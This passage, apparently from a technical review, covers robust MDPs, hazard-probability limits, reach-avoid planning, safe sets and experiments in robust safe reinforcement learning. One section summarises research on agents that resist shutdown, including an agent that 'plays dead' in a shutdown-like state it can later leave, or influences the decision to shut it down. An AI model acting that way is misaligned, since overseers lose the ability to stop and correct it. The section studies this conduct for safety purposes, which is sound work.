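The first three guarantees hold if the true model is in U. The expected cost equals the hazard probability if the only cost is 1 for entering F, the run ends on entry, and costs are not discounted. A hazard limit is therefore a special case of a cost limit.

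Suppose a robot can do a job in two ways. The fast way pays 10 and has a hazard probability of up to 0.08. The slow way pays 6 and has a hazard probability of up to 0.03. A hazard costs 50, so the worst-case returns are

fast: 10 − 0.08 × 50 = 6.0
slow: 6 − 0.03 × 50 = 4.5

The fast way has the better worst-case return, but it exceeds a limit of 0.05 on the hazard probability. A risk measure over these models would not rank the slow way higher either, because the fast way has a value of at least 6.0 under every model and the slow way has a value of at most 6.

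No single hazard penalty makes worst-case return reproduce the limit for every job. Here the penalty would have to exceed 80 for worst-case return to favour the slow way, but that threshold depends on what the alternatives earn. It would be 20 if the slow way earned 9, and 180 if it earned 1. At a penalty of 180, however, the robot would refuse a slow job that earned 5, since 5 − 0.03 × 180 is negative, even though the job is within the limit.

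A limit may leave the planner with no acceptable policy. It must also specify the period it covers, because small risks add up over many jobs, as they did over the ten crossings.

### Computing the worst-case chance of a hazard

For an sa-rectangular set, the planner can find the lowest achievable worst-case hazard probability, h(s), by solving

h(s) = min_a max_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) h(s′),

with h = 1 in F and h = 0 wherever the run has ended safely. The planner starts with h = 0 everywhere outside F and repeats the update, and the values rise towards the answer.

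Set weights work here as they did before, with two advantages. Every forbidden state has the value 1 by definition, so a low weight on it raises the worst-case risk as intended, even if the reward function omits the harm. And if all the other outcomes end the run safely, the whole uncertainty budget goes toward making the hazard more likely, and none goes to a mildly bad outcome. At the loading bay, hazard weights of 0.25, 1 and 4 give worst-case collision probabilities of 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07. Of these weights, only 4 lets the robot cross if the limit is 0.08 per crossing.

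A collision can be more likely over a whole run than in a single step. Suppose a robot that turns back tries again until it gets across or hits someone. Its nominal collision probability is 0.05/0.75 ≈ 0.067, and its worst case under the uniform set is 0.10/0.75 ≈ 0.133. Discounting understates this risk. With γ = 0.99, a certain collision 100 steps ahead contributes only 0.37 to a discounted cost, so a limit on discounted cost is not a limit on collision probability.

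### Maximising return under a hazard limit

A limit on the whole run links decisions in different states, because risk taken early leaves less room for risk later. Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu (2016), in *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints*, handle this by giving the agent a risk allowance, which they add to the state. The allowance starts at the limit η. Each action uses up its worst-case probability of entering F in the next step:

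c(s,a) = max_{P ∈ U} Σ_{s′ ∈ F} P(s′ | s, a)

The planner then works in two steps:

1. Remove every action that could make the allowance negative on some possible path. This may leave an earlier state with no safe action, so repeat the check until nothing changes.
2. Solve the usual robust problem with the remaining actions.

The resulting policy always meets the limit, but the method can reject better policies that also meet it. It adds up the risks along a path without accounting for the chance that the run ends earlier. In one of the paper's examples, a policy faces a worst-case risk of 0.3 at each of two steps. The sum is 0.6, but the actual worst-case probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. With a limit of 0.55, the method rejects this policy and chooses one that reaches the goal later. The sum is close to the actual probability when the total risk is small.

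Loops make the problem worse. Each attempt at the loading bay uses 0.10 of the allowance, so with an allowance of 0.15 the robot may try only once, even though the total risk of unlimited retries is 0.133, which is within the allowance. Dimitrova and colleagues suggest treating any state from which disaster is unavoidable as forbidden. This fixes one of their examples but not the loading bay, where the robot usually gets across.

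The best policy under a hazard limit may also have to randomise. In another of their examples, one policy has no risk and a return of 0.3, while another has a risk of 0.0975 and a return of 0.9025. With a limit of 0.05, the agent can toss a coin between them, for a risk of 0.04875 and a return of about 0.60. The two-step method excludes the coin toss because it checks every path. Excluding it could be an advantage in practice, because although the coin toss keeps the average risk within the limit, the people near the robot face almost twice the limit in half of the runs.

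The method also assumes that the same transitions are possible in every model. The uniform set at the loading bay violates this assumption because it includes a model with no collisions. The planner can avoid the problem by treating a transition as possible if any model allows it, although this may rule out more actions.

### Reaching a goal while avoiding hazards

If standing still is safe, a robot can bring its hazard probability to zero by never moving. A reach-avoid objective instead maximises the worst-case probability of reaching a goal before entering a forbidden state. The recursion is the same as for h, except that the agent maximises, nature minimises, the goal has value 1 and forbidden states have value 0.

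*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2022) applies this objective to systems with continuous states, where a controller switches between a few modes and random noise disturbs every step. The dynamics are known, but the noise distribution is only assumed to lie within a Wasserstein distance ε of a nominal one, which may come from data. The method divides the state space into regions and bounds the probability of moving between them under the nominal noise. These bounds define an uncertainty set, which the method then widens to include all noise distributions within ε. Robust value iteration, which uses linear programs to find the worst-case transition probabilities, gives a strategy for the resulting robust MDP and a lower bound on that strategy's probability of success in the original system.

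Unlike the two-step method, this approach lets a transition be possible in some models and impossible in others. This matters when the nominal distribution comes from samples, which may not include the most extreme noise. Gracia and colleagues also prove that, when there is no deadline, value iteration converges and the best strategy needs no memory. Their guarantee requires the noise to be independent and identically distributed across steps.

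*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski, 2024) checks a fixed policy instead of looking for the best one. It also uses Wasserstein sets, and computes an upper bound on the worst-case probability of hitting an unsafe state before the goal. A policy passes if its bound is below the permitted level, but one with a higher bound may still be safe, because the bound can be too high. The paper defines the distance between states y and z as |y − z|, so the numbering of the states, much like set weights, affects how easily nature can move probability to an unsafe state.

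A reach-avoid objective counts every failure equally, which can make it a poor safety requirement. Suppose one route has a 0.08 chance of a collision and otherwise reaches the goal, while another has a 0.01 chance of a collision and a 0.10 chance of giving up. The success probabilities are 0.92 and 0.89, so the planner picks the route with eight times the collision risk. If giving up is harmless, the planner needs a separate limit on collisions.

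### Why multipliers can fail for robust constraints

For a problem with a general cost limit, the usual method is to put a price on violating the limit. Let V₀ be the worst-case return, and let V₁ be the worst-case value of a second reward that has to be at least d. A cost limit fits this form if the second reward is minus the cost. The method introduces a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and works with

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) − λ · (d − V₁(π)).

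A Lagrangian method maximises L over policies, raising λ if the resulting policy violates the limit and lowering λ if there is room to spare. This relies on strong duality, meaning that maximising over policies and minimising over λ gives the same value in either order. In an ordinary constrained MDP, strong duality holds under mild conditions because the objective and constraint returns are both linear in the policy's visit frequencies. In a robust problem, however, the worst-case model for the objective can differ from the worst-case model for the constraint.

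Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a two-state counterexample, which can be put in terms of inspections. A robot earns 1 for each step at work and must also visit an inspection station, where it earns a second reward of 1 and then returns to work. At each step at work, it tries to go to the station with probability x. An attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for the return is 0.75, because visits take the robot away from work, and the worst case for inspections is 0.25. With γ = 0.5,

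V₀ = 1 / (0.5 + 0.1875x) and V₁ = 0.125x / (0.5 + 0.0625x).

Suppose that V₁ has to be at least 0.1:

| Chance of trying, x | V₀ | V₁ | V₀ + 2.45·V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 2.00 |

The best policy that meets the requirement has x ≈ 0.42, but it doesn't maximise L for any λ. Eliminating x gives V₀ = (2 − V₁) / (1 + V₁), a curve that lies below the straight line between its ends, so L is always largest at an end. The robot never tries to visit the station if λ is below about 2.45, and always tries if λ is above it. The dual problem has a value of 1.755, higher than the 1.727 that this kind of policy can achieve. If the success probability were known, V₀ would equal 2 − V₁, a straight line, and the two values would be equal.

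(The paper sets the requirement at 1 and reports a gap of 21/22, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. Its formulas do give a valid counterexample with a requirement of 0.1.)

The gap in this example closes if the robot can randomize once, at the start of the run, choosing with probability 0.45 to try for an inspection at every opportunity and otherwise never to try. This guarantees V₁ = 0.1 and V₀ = 1.755, but the robot is never inspected in 55 per cent of runs. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and co-authors that strong duality holds for a different class of policies. They also point out that a multiplier method may still converge when there is a duality gap.

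Their rectified method works without multipliers. It tracks d₀, the return of the last acceptable policy, and evaluates the current policy's worst-case values in each round:

- If a safety value is below its limit by more than a tolerance δ, the method updates the policy to raise that value.
- If the safety values are acceptable but the return is more than δ below d₀, it updates the policy to raise the return.
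- If everything is within tolerance, it saves the policy and sets d₀ to its return.

The printed pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged in the last case, so the same policy would be acceptable again in the next round and progress would stop. A working implementation has to try to improve the return in that case.

After T rounds, the expected shortfall from the best return is at most of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest total-variation distance between two models in the set at any state and action. The bound on violations of the safety limit has the same form. More rounds shrink only the first term, so the guarantee is weakest for large uncertainty sets, where the planner needs it most. At the loading bay, lowering the hazard weight from 1 to 0.25 raises c from 0.10 to about 0.15. The proof also assumes accurate estimates of the worst-case values and a minimum chance of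 visiting every state. An earlier version of the paper omitted c, a mistake found during public review. The paper compares its result with a 2025 method by Kitamura and co-authors, whose guaranteed error shrinks to zero, but more slowly.

### Risk measures over models

A planner with a probability distribution over models doesn't have to treat all models in a set alike. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, separates uncertainty about the model from the randomness that remains when the model is known. For uncertainty about the model, he applies a risk measure to R(π, P), which is already an average over runs. Two common measures, for a random return X and a small α, are

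VaR_α[X] = max { t : Pr[X ≥ t] ≥ 1 − α }
CVaR_α[X] = max_z { z − (1/α) · E[ max(z − X, 0) ] }.

The percentile criterion maximises value at risk (VaR). Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is roughly the average return in the worst α share of cases. Using the minimum as the risk measure gives the ordinary robust objective.

VaR ignores how bad the excluded cases are. Suppose that the fast job's hazard probability is 0.04 with 95 per cent confidence but could be 0.5, and that the slow job's is known to be 0.03. The fast job returns 8 under the likely model and −15 under the other. With α = 0.1,

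| Job | Mean return | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6.85 | 8 | −3.5 |
| Slow | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Only CVaR favours the slow job. If the unlikely model were even worse, the fast job's VaR would still be 8. CVaR is never higher than VaR, so a CVaR guarantee is also a valid percentile guarantee.

These measures do not limit a danger whose probability is known. If the fast job's hazard probability is known to be 0.08, there is only one model, and both measures equal the ordinary expected return. To guard against bad outcomes on individual runs, the planner must apply the risk measure to the return of a single run. Petrik notes that for VaR this makes the problem NP-hard and means the best policy depends on history.

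A common shortcut applies CVaR separately at each step. This is equivalent to a robust Bellman equation with the uncertainty set

{ p : p(s′) ≤ p̄(s′)/α for every s′ }.

With α = 0.5, a collision probability of 0.05 can rise to 0.10, but an estimated accident probability of zero stays at zero. The shortcut also approximates the risk of the total return poorly, and it can assign different values to two policies with the same return distribution.

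### Robust safe sets

Some requirements allow no failures. A robust safe set contains every state from which a controller can avoid failure forever under any disturbances within stated bounds. Its definition doesn't use probabilities. Suppose a robot is moving towards a ledge at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop. If a wet floor can halve its braking, it needs 2 metres, so at this speed the safe set starts 2 metres from the ledge.

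Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, compute safe sets from a safety margin g(x), such as the distance to the ledge, which is negative in failure states. The next state is f(x, u, d), where u is the control and d is the disturbance. The smallest margin that the controller can maintain in the worst case satisfies the Isaacs equation,

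V(x) = min { g(x), max_u min_d V( f(x, u, d) ) }.

The safe set contains the states where V(x) ≥ 0. A safety filter checks each control that the robot's ordinary program proposes and changes it only if necessary. The new filter chooses the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies

min_d min { g(x), V( f(x, u, d) ) } ≥ β(V(x)),

where β(r) is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. For example, β(r) = 0.9r lets the robot lose at most 10 per cent of its margin in one step, so the filter starts to act before the last possible moment.

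Exact computation is too slow for a robot with many joints, so Oh and colleagues train one neural network to estimate the margin and another to find the worst disturbance. The formal guarantee then covers only disturbance strategies close to the learned one. The filter had no failures in 50 simulated trials with a four-legged robot, which puts the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate at nearly 6 per cent.

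If the requirement is zero risk, most set weights make no difference. At the loading bay, any finite hazard weight allows a positive probability of collision, so the robot may never cross. An infinite weight would rule out a collision only if its nominal probability were zero. Robust safe sets are therefore best suited to disturbances with known physical limits, such as a maximum wind force or a minimum braking power.

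### When several policies tie

Two policies can have the same worst-case return but very different returns under other transition probabilities. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which only one state gives a reward. One action reaches that state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is zero, so both actions return zero. If ξ is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, they return 4.5 and 6.2. The second action is better for every ξ above zero, but an objective that considers only the worst case ranks the two equally.

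A policy dominates another if it is at least as good under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. Abate and colleagues show that, for s-rectangular sets, some best-effort policy always has the best worst-case return. Their algorithm finds the policies with the best worst-case return, then keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable model. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns change as the model moves away from either extreme.

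Tests of the tie rule used grid worlds where an agent could choose between an action with a fixed slipping probability and a better one whose slipping probability was uncertain but never higher. PRISM, a widely used model checker, chose the better action in about 21 to 23 per cent of states when the input listed it last and 85 to 90 per cent when it came first. With the tie rule the figure was always 100 per cent, and the second pass less than doubled the running time.

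This rule compares returns, so it may pick the more dangerous policy. If a hazard reduces the return by exactly 80, the fast and slow jobs both have a worst-case return of 3.6. If both hazard probabilities could also be zero, the best-case returns are 10 and 6, and the algorithm picks the fast job. Each job does better than the other under some models, so neither dominates and both are best-effort. A safety-minded planner could instead break the tie in favour of the job with the lower worst-case hazard probability.

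Ties between policies are a particular concern for hazard probabilities. If the uncertainty set is so large that every policy has a worst-case hazard probability of 1, a careless policy scores as well as a careful one. Abate and colleagues handle only exact ties and leave near-ties for future work.

### Does a safe policy stay safe when the model changes?

Robust planning looks for a policy that performs well across a stated set of models. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) instead studies whether a policy that is safe in one model is still safe in a similar one, for AI agents that might resist shutdown. The paper represents shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it enters, and proves results for two kinds of agent.

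Suppose that, for a known reward, every policy within ε of the optimum shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. For example, a standby state might earn the same reward as shutdown but give the agent a 0.1 per cent chance of waking at each step. The two states look alike over a short period, but the agent has a 63 per cent chance of waking within 1,000 steps. The result needs this exception because an arbitrarily small change to the model can create such a state.

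The similarity measure, a bisimulation metric, compares rewards and future behaviour. It can compare models with different numbers of states, whereas a robust MDP normally fixes the set of states and varies only the transition probabilities or rewards.

The other result concerns a fixed policy that responds smoothly to its input, such as a language model. For a language model, states are numerical representations of text, and actions are the next pieces of text. Gunter and colleagues bound how quickly the probability of not shutting down can rise as the inputs move away from the tested ones. The bound depends on how quickly the policy settles into its long-run behaviour in the original model.

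Both results assume a finite number of states and a fixed policy, although the state can include the agent's memory. The basic model also assumes the agent can observe its whole environment, which, according to the paper, is more of a limitation for near-optimal agents than for language models. The results do not rule out an agent that resists shutdown for a while, or influences the decision to shut it down, as long as it eventually shuts down. The result for near-optimal agents also requires using the reward the agent actually pursues, so it does not cover an agent that learned a different goal from the one its designers intended.

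### What no choice of weights repairs

Weighting the uncertainty set cannot correct a wrong objective. If the list of forbidden states includes hitting a person but not blocking a fire exit, a planner that minimises hazard probability may park the robot in front of the exit, whatever the weights are.

Weights also cannot cover a state that the model leaves out. If the model has no state for a falling pallet, no distribution in the uncertainty set can assign probability to one. The designer could add a general "unknown failure" state with a nominal probability of zero and a finite weight. But with uniform weights and a budget of 0.1, every action would have a worst-case failure probability of at least 0.05, including actions that are almost certainly harmless. Someone still has to judge where an unknown failure is plausible and how bad it would be.

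Finally, the true model may lie outside the set. The slow job meets the limit of 0.05 because its hazard probability is assumed to be at most 0.03. If people get used to the robot and walk closer to it, the true probability could rise to 0.07. A lower hazard weight might have allowed for this, but the planner would still calculate a worst case of 0.03, with no sign of the error. Seven hazards in 100 jobs would be good evidence against that figure, since a rate of 0.03 produces seven or more only about 3 per cent of the time, but that evidence would come only after the harm had happened.

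## What have experiments with learned policies shown?

Exact methods for finding the worst model need a list of states or successors. A walking robot's state consists of joint angles and speeds, which can take infinitely many values, so a neural network usually learns the policy by trial and error in a simulator. Because the learner cannot search the whole uncertainty set at every update, it samples some perturbations or trains against an attacker. In two 2026 studies that measured safety directly, policies trained this way usually broke safety limits less often than standard ones, but some still broke them in a large share of tests. Neither study gave dangerous states a weight in the uncertainty set.

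### A risk measure over sampled models

Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU), a method from 2023, samples five models close to the simulator for each recorded transition. It then combines their values with a risk measure that gives more weight to the worse models, rather than searching for the single worst one. The original tests used five simulated tasks with pole-balancing, two-legged and four-legged machines, and five training runs per task. The agent trained in one version of the simulator and was then tested in versions with a different pole length, torso length or torso density.

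RAMU kept to its safety limits about as well as, or better than, agents trained on many randomised simulators. Sampling models from a wider range made the policies safer but lowered their reward. The experimenters set each safety limit at a level where an ordinary safe learner could still do the task well, so the tests provide little evidence about limits that conflict sharply with the task.

### Weighting several levels of noise

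Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, weight several levels of uncertainty instead of taking the single worst. At each of K levels, their method adds random noise to the state five times and averages the estimated values. A small network gives level k a weight g_k between 0 and 1. A group of levels can weigh more than the sum of its parts:

m(A ∪ B) = m(A) + m(B) + λ · m(A) · m(B) for groups A and B with no level in common,

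where λ makes all the levels together weigh 1. A positive λ is meant to capture errors that do more harm together than separately. With the values sorted from lowest to highest, V_1 to V_K, the combined value is the Choquet integral,

Σ_i V_i · [ m({i, …, K}) − m({i+1, …, K}) ].

Suppose two levels have values of −20 and 8, each with a weight of 0.3. The lower value then counts for 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the result is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 8 = −11.6. The operator is therefore more cautious than the plain average, which is −6, and less cautious than the worst case, which is −20.

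These weights change the values the agent learns, unlike the error weights in a convergence proof. But they are assigned to noise levels rather than successor states, so they cannot make the agent more cautious about collisions in particular.

It is unclear how much of this the experiments tested. According to the main text, a softmax produces the weights, so they sum to 1, λ is zero, and the operator is an ordinary weighted average. (The appendix mentions a sigmoid, which would avoid this.) The printed formula for rewards also sorts the values in the opposite order, so the result in the example would be −0.4, above the plain average, instead of −11.6. The network learns its weights by matching the returns seen in training, which favours accurate predictions over cautious ones. The gains may therefore come largely from averaging over noisy copies of the state.

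Wan and colleagues added their operator to three standard safe-learning algorithms (PPOL, CUP and CPPO). They tested these on four tasks. In two, a cart has to keep a pole within 0.2 radians of upright, and in the other two, a drone has to stay within a band of heights. They added noise to the observations, disturbed the controls, or changed masses and lengths. Each result is an average over ten training runs with ten episodes each. The table gives the return and the share of violations when the controls are disturbed.

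| Method | Pole, balancing | Pole, tracking a path | Drone, hovering | Drone, tracking a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOL | 99 / 27% | 95 / 18% | 58 / 52% | 104 / 81% |
| Fuz-PPOL | 102 / 24% | 120 / 18% | 67 / 43% | 99 / 64% |
| CUP | 42 / 30% | 73 / 20% | 58 / 56% | 67 / 37% |
| Fuz-CUP | 87 / 23% | 106 / 18% | 94 / 39% | 112 / 33% |
| CPPO | 76 / 36% | 113 / 26% | 54 / 36% | 76 / 72% |
| Fuz-CPPO | 98 / 26% | 107 / 21% | 87 / 33% | 79 / 67% |
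| RAMU | 86 / 28% | 70 / 18% | 28 / 59% | 61 / 53% |

The three perturbations give 36 comparisons between an algorithm and its Fuz-RL version. With Fuz-RL, the share of violations fell in 29, stayed the same in five and rose in two, and the return rose in 31. The paper's figure of 94.9 per cent for better safety seems to count the ties as improvements. Compared with RAMU, Fuz-RL had the higher return in 30 of 36 comparisons, but its share of violations was lower in 16, the same in three and higher in 17.

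Even the best drone policy in the last column broke the height limit a third of the time. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. On that task, Fuz-CUP's rate was 33 per cent with a standard deviation of 9 points, and CUP's was 37 per cent with a standard deviation of 13 points. The strength of the observation noise is also uncertain, because the main text gives a scale of up to 1 and the appendix gives 0.1.

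Another test used a simulated power grid with ten generators, whose frequency had to stay between 59.8 and 60.2 hertz. Fuz-PPOL reduced violations from 17 to 14 per cent with noisy measurements, and from 52 to 47 per cent when the generators' physical properties drifted. The paper does not give the number of runs for this test.

### What the 97 per cent safety rate measures

The most striking safety figures in *Fuz-RL* come from a toy problem in the appendix, not from these tasks. In it, a point's position and speed must both stay between −2 and 2. The designers placed the two highest reward peaks just outside those limits, at (2.2, 2.2) and (−2.2, −2.2), to give the agent an incentive to cross them. Wan and colleagues report a "97% safety rate" for their method and 32.6% boundary violations for methods without robustness. They do not say whether either figure counts runs, time steps or something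 else, so the two may not be comparable.

On the same problem, a strict worst-case method never left the permitted region. It kept to a robust safe set that covers only 23.6 per cent of the permitted states, and Fuz-RL's return was 2.17 times as high. So the 97 per cent is better than ignoring uncertainty but worse than full worst-case control. Whether the extra return justifies the remaining failures depends on how serious a failure would be, which the toy problem does not show.

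### Uneven errors in what the agent sees

An agent with a perfect model can still fail if it misreads its own state. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) studies this problem in trained policies. The agent chooses its action based on a false state ŝ, while the environment transitions from the true state s with its usual probabilities. The uncertainty set therefore contains observations rather than transition models, which means it can represent a faulty speed sensor but not a wrong estimate of the collision rate.

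An L∞ ball allows the same error in every measurement, in every state. Chen and his co-authors replace it with a box whose half-widths r_i(s) depend on both:

|ŝ_i − s_i| ≤ r_i(s) for every measurement i.

A small test shows why it might matter to weight errors in some readings more than others. A simulated one-legged hopping robot earned a reward of about 3,548 per episode with correct readings. Adding 0.4 to the reading of its torso's angle barely changed the reward, at 3,584, but adding 0.4 to the reading of the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415.

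To build the box, Chen and colleagues choose a tolerance β, the largest loss of discounted return that they are willing to allow. They then look for the widest box, averaged over the states that the policy visits, whose estimated loss stays within β. After several approximations the answer is

r_i(s) = (κ − |g_i(s)|) / M_i(s).

Here g_i estimates how quickly a small error in measurement i changes the value of the agent's action. M_i estimates how fast the harm accelerates as the error grows, and includes a penalty for errors that change the policy's behaviour a lot. The constant κ rises with β. If κ is 1 and M_i is 2, a measurement with g_i = 0.2 has a half-width of 0.4, and one with g_i = 0.8 has a half-width of 0.1.

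The box is thus narrowest where an error would do the most harm, just as uncertainty sets are when their weights are fitted to raise a guarantee. This makes it useful for testing how much sensor error a policy can tolerate. It isn't designed to find the most damaging errors, and the results reflect that.

The experiments covered three simulated walking and running robots and four training algorithms (three of them designed to resist false observations), with four training runs for each combination. Four attack methods searched each set for harmful observations. The largest loss found in any of the non-uniform sets exceeded the largest loss in any of the L∞ balls for only two of the 12 combinations of robot and algorithm:

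| Robot and algorithm | Largest loss, L∞ balls | Largest loss, non-uniform sets |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 399.2 | 34.2 |
| Walker2d, ATLA-PPO | 191.5 | 12.3 |

The first two rows are the exceptions. The non-uniform sets and the L∞ balls were not matched in size, and the non-uniform sets allowed larger errors for SA-PPO than for the other algorithms on nearly every measurement of the hopper. The losses in these rows could reflect weaknesses that an L∞ ball misses, but a larger L∞ ball might have caused the same losses.

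The tolerance β is a rough guide to the largest loss found, which was within β in 37 of 48 settings but reached about 128 for two policies with a tolerance of 40. The theoretical limit on such overshoots is too loose to be useful in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty setting of 0.15 (the value used for PPO on the hopper) and a maximum advantage of 1 for any action, it allows an overshoot of about 3.3 million.

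The study also measured returns, not safety violations, and discounted returns can understate a late failure. Under the strongest type of attack at β = 40, the SA-PPO hopper lost about 12 per cent of its discounted return but 63 per cent of its undiscounted reward.

### Errors linked over time

Sensor errors often build up from one moment to the next. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, model this by limiting how much the observation error p_t can change in one step:

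‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε_t, where ε_t = ε_{t−1} + α ‖p_{t−1}‖.

The permitted change grows as the attack continues, but every error must still lie in the same L∞ ball as in the ordinary attacks. Linking the errors can therefore only reduce the attacker's options, so an optimal unlinked attack would do at least as much damage as any linked one. If a linked attack does more damage in a test, the unlinked attacks were not optimal.

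To defend the agent, TCRL estimates the highest future cost an attacker could inflict by choosing a false observation separately at each step, and keeps that estimate below a limit. (The printed training target uses the lowest cost where the definition requires the highest, presumably a misprint.) TCRL also discourages predictable patterns in the rewards, which an attacker could learn to exploit.

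The tests used a simulated ball and a simulated car that had to follow a circle or run fast between two boundaries. Leaving the safe area or speeding added cost. Each result is an average over ten random seeds and 50 episodes. The strongest baseline was trained against a "max-cost" attacker, which picks the observation with the highest expected cost and ignores links between time steps.

| Task | Attack | Max-cost training: cost (reward) | TCRL: cost (reward) |
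|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | Linked | 25.32 (522) | 3.84 (709) |
| Ball, circle | Max-cost | 8.58 (724) | 15.56 (754) |
| Ball, run | Linked | 29.32 (962) | 1.56 (1,155) |
| Ball, run | Max-cost | 4.58 (1,155) | 6.62 (1,155) |
| Car, circle | Linked | 2.80 (116) | 2.38 (177) |
| Car, circle | Max-cost | 2.74 (114) | 7.58 (178) |
| Car, run | Linked | 0.36 (598) | 0.18 (900) |
| Car, run | Max-cost | 0.44 (856) | 0.72 (862) |

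Each method does best against the attack it was designed for. In a worst-case comparison, which should use the most damaging of the four tested attacks for each policy, TCRL has the lower cost in both ball tasks and the higher cost in both car tasks. The paper's headline cost reduction of up to 190.77 times comes from comparing TCRL with a baseline trained on random noise, which had a cost of 34.52 in the last task. In the same task, the max-cost baseline had a cost of 0.36 and TCRL had a cost of 0.18, both with standard deviations above 0.2.

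The linked attack may also be a weak test of safety. It is meant to lower reward and raise cost, yet TCRL's reward was 6 to 18 per cent higher under attack than without it in all four tasks. Cost increased much less than reward, so leaving the observations alone would have met the attack's objective better. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the policy's cautious behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the attack worked poorly against this policy, in which case the low costs under attack are weak evidence of safety.

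The most useful evidence may come from a test that removed one part of the method at a time. Without the worst-case cost estimate, the cost under the linked attack rose from 1.56 to 27.60 in the ball's running task and from 0.18 to 20.52 in the car's. Without the reward defences, the cost stayed low in all four tasks and fell to zero in two of them, but the reward dropped. Any safety the method provides therefore seems to come from the worst-case cost estimate.

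### Certified bounds for risk-averse policies

An attack shows that a policy can fail by at least some amount. A certificate works from the other side and bounds the damage of every attack within a stated limit. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, compute such bounds for the exponential utility of the total reward R,

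(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

which is approximately the mean of R plus β/2 times its variance. (This β measures attitude to risk, and is unrelated to the tolerance above.) A more negative β penalises variable outcomes more.

The method adds random noise to each observation before the agent acts. If an attacker shifts the observation slightly, the noisy versions of the true and false readings still overlap, so the agent's behaviour can't change completely. For noise with standard deviation σ and a shift of at most ε, the probability of any outcome changes by at most

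2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05 this is about 0.38. A policy that normally lands a spacecraft safely 95 per cent of the time would then be certain to land it at least 57 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues trained policies with different levels of risk aversion for a simulated moon landing, a pole-balancing task and a machine that wears out. Moderate risk aversion in training generally raised the certified bound, even when the bound itself was risk-neutral, but too much lowered it. In the moon landing, the bound improved as the risk-aversion value used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

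The machine problem illustrates a possible explanation. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse policy has a lower threshold. If a reading understates the wear, the repair comes late, but at a less dangerous level of wear than it would with a higher threshold. If the threshold is too low, though, the cost of needless repairs outweighs this benefit.

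The certificates have serious limits. They assume that the attacker changes only the first observation, so they do not directly cover a sensor that is wrong throughout a run. They also guarantee little for large shifts, where risk-averse training has its greatest advantage. In the moon landing, a shift of 0.3 already brings the formula above to 0.997, which allows almost any change in behaviour, and the tests used shifts of up to 1. Finally, the certificates concern total reward, not the chance of a crash.

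### From a measured rate to a safety claim

The violation rate in these tests is an average over the errors that the experimenters chose to simulate, so a low rate is not a worst-case guarantee. None of these studies tested a physical robot or a deployed system, and the power grid was also simulated.

Sample size is a further problem, because episodes from the same trained policy are not independent evidence about the training method. If ten training runs all produce safe policies, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 26 per cent of training runs would produce an unsafe one. With four runs, the figure is 53 per cent. Running thousands of episodes with each policy does not lower either figure.

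None of the experiments isolates the effect of weighting dangerous states. Fuz-RL weights noise levels, the non-uniform boxes allow more error where it does less harm, and TCRL's attackers use a uniform ball. Hwang and Hong's neighbour-restricted set comes closer, but it limits where nature can send the agent rather than weighting hazards. A direct test would train the same algorithm with a uniform set and with a set that has low weights on labelled hazards, adjusting the budgets to give both sets equal coverage. It would count collisions under errors chosen by someone else, including some that involve unlabelled hazards. The test would need about 435 independent runs for each set to detect a fall in the collision rate from 10 to 5 per cent with 80 per cent power.
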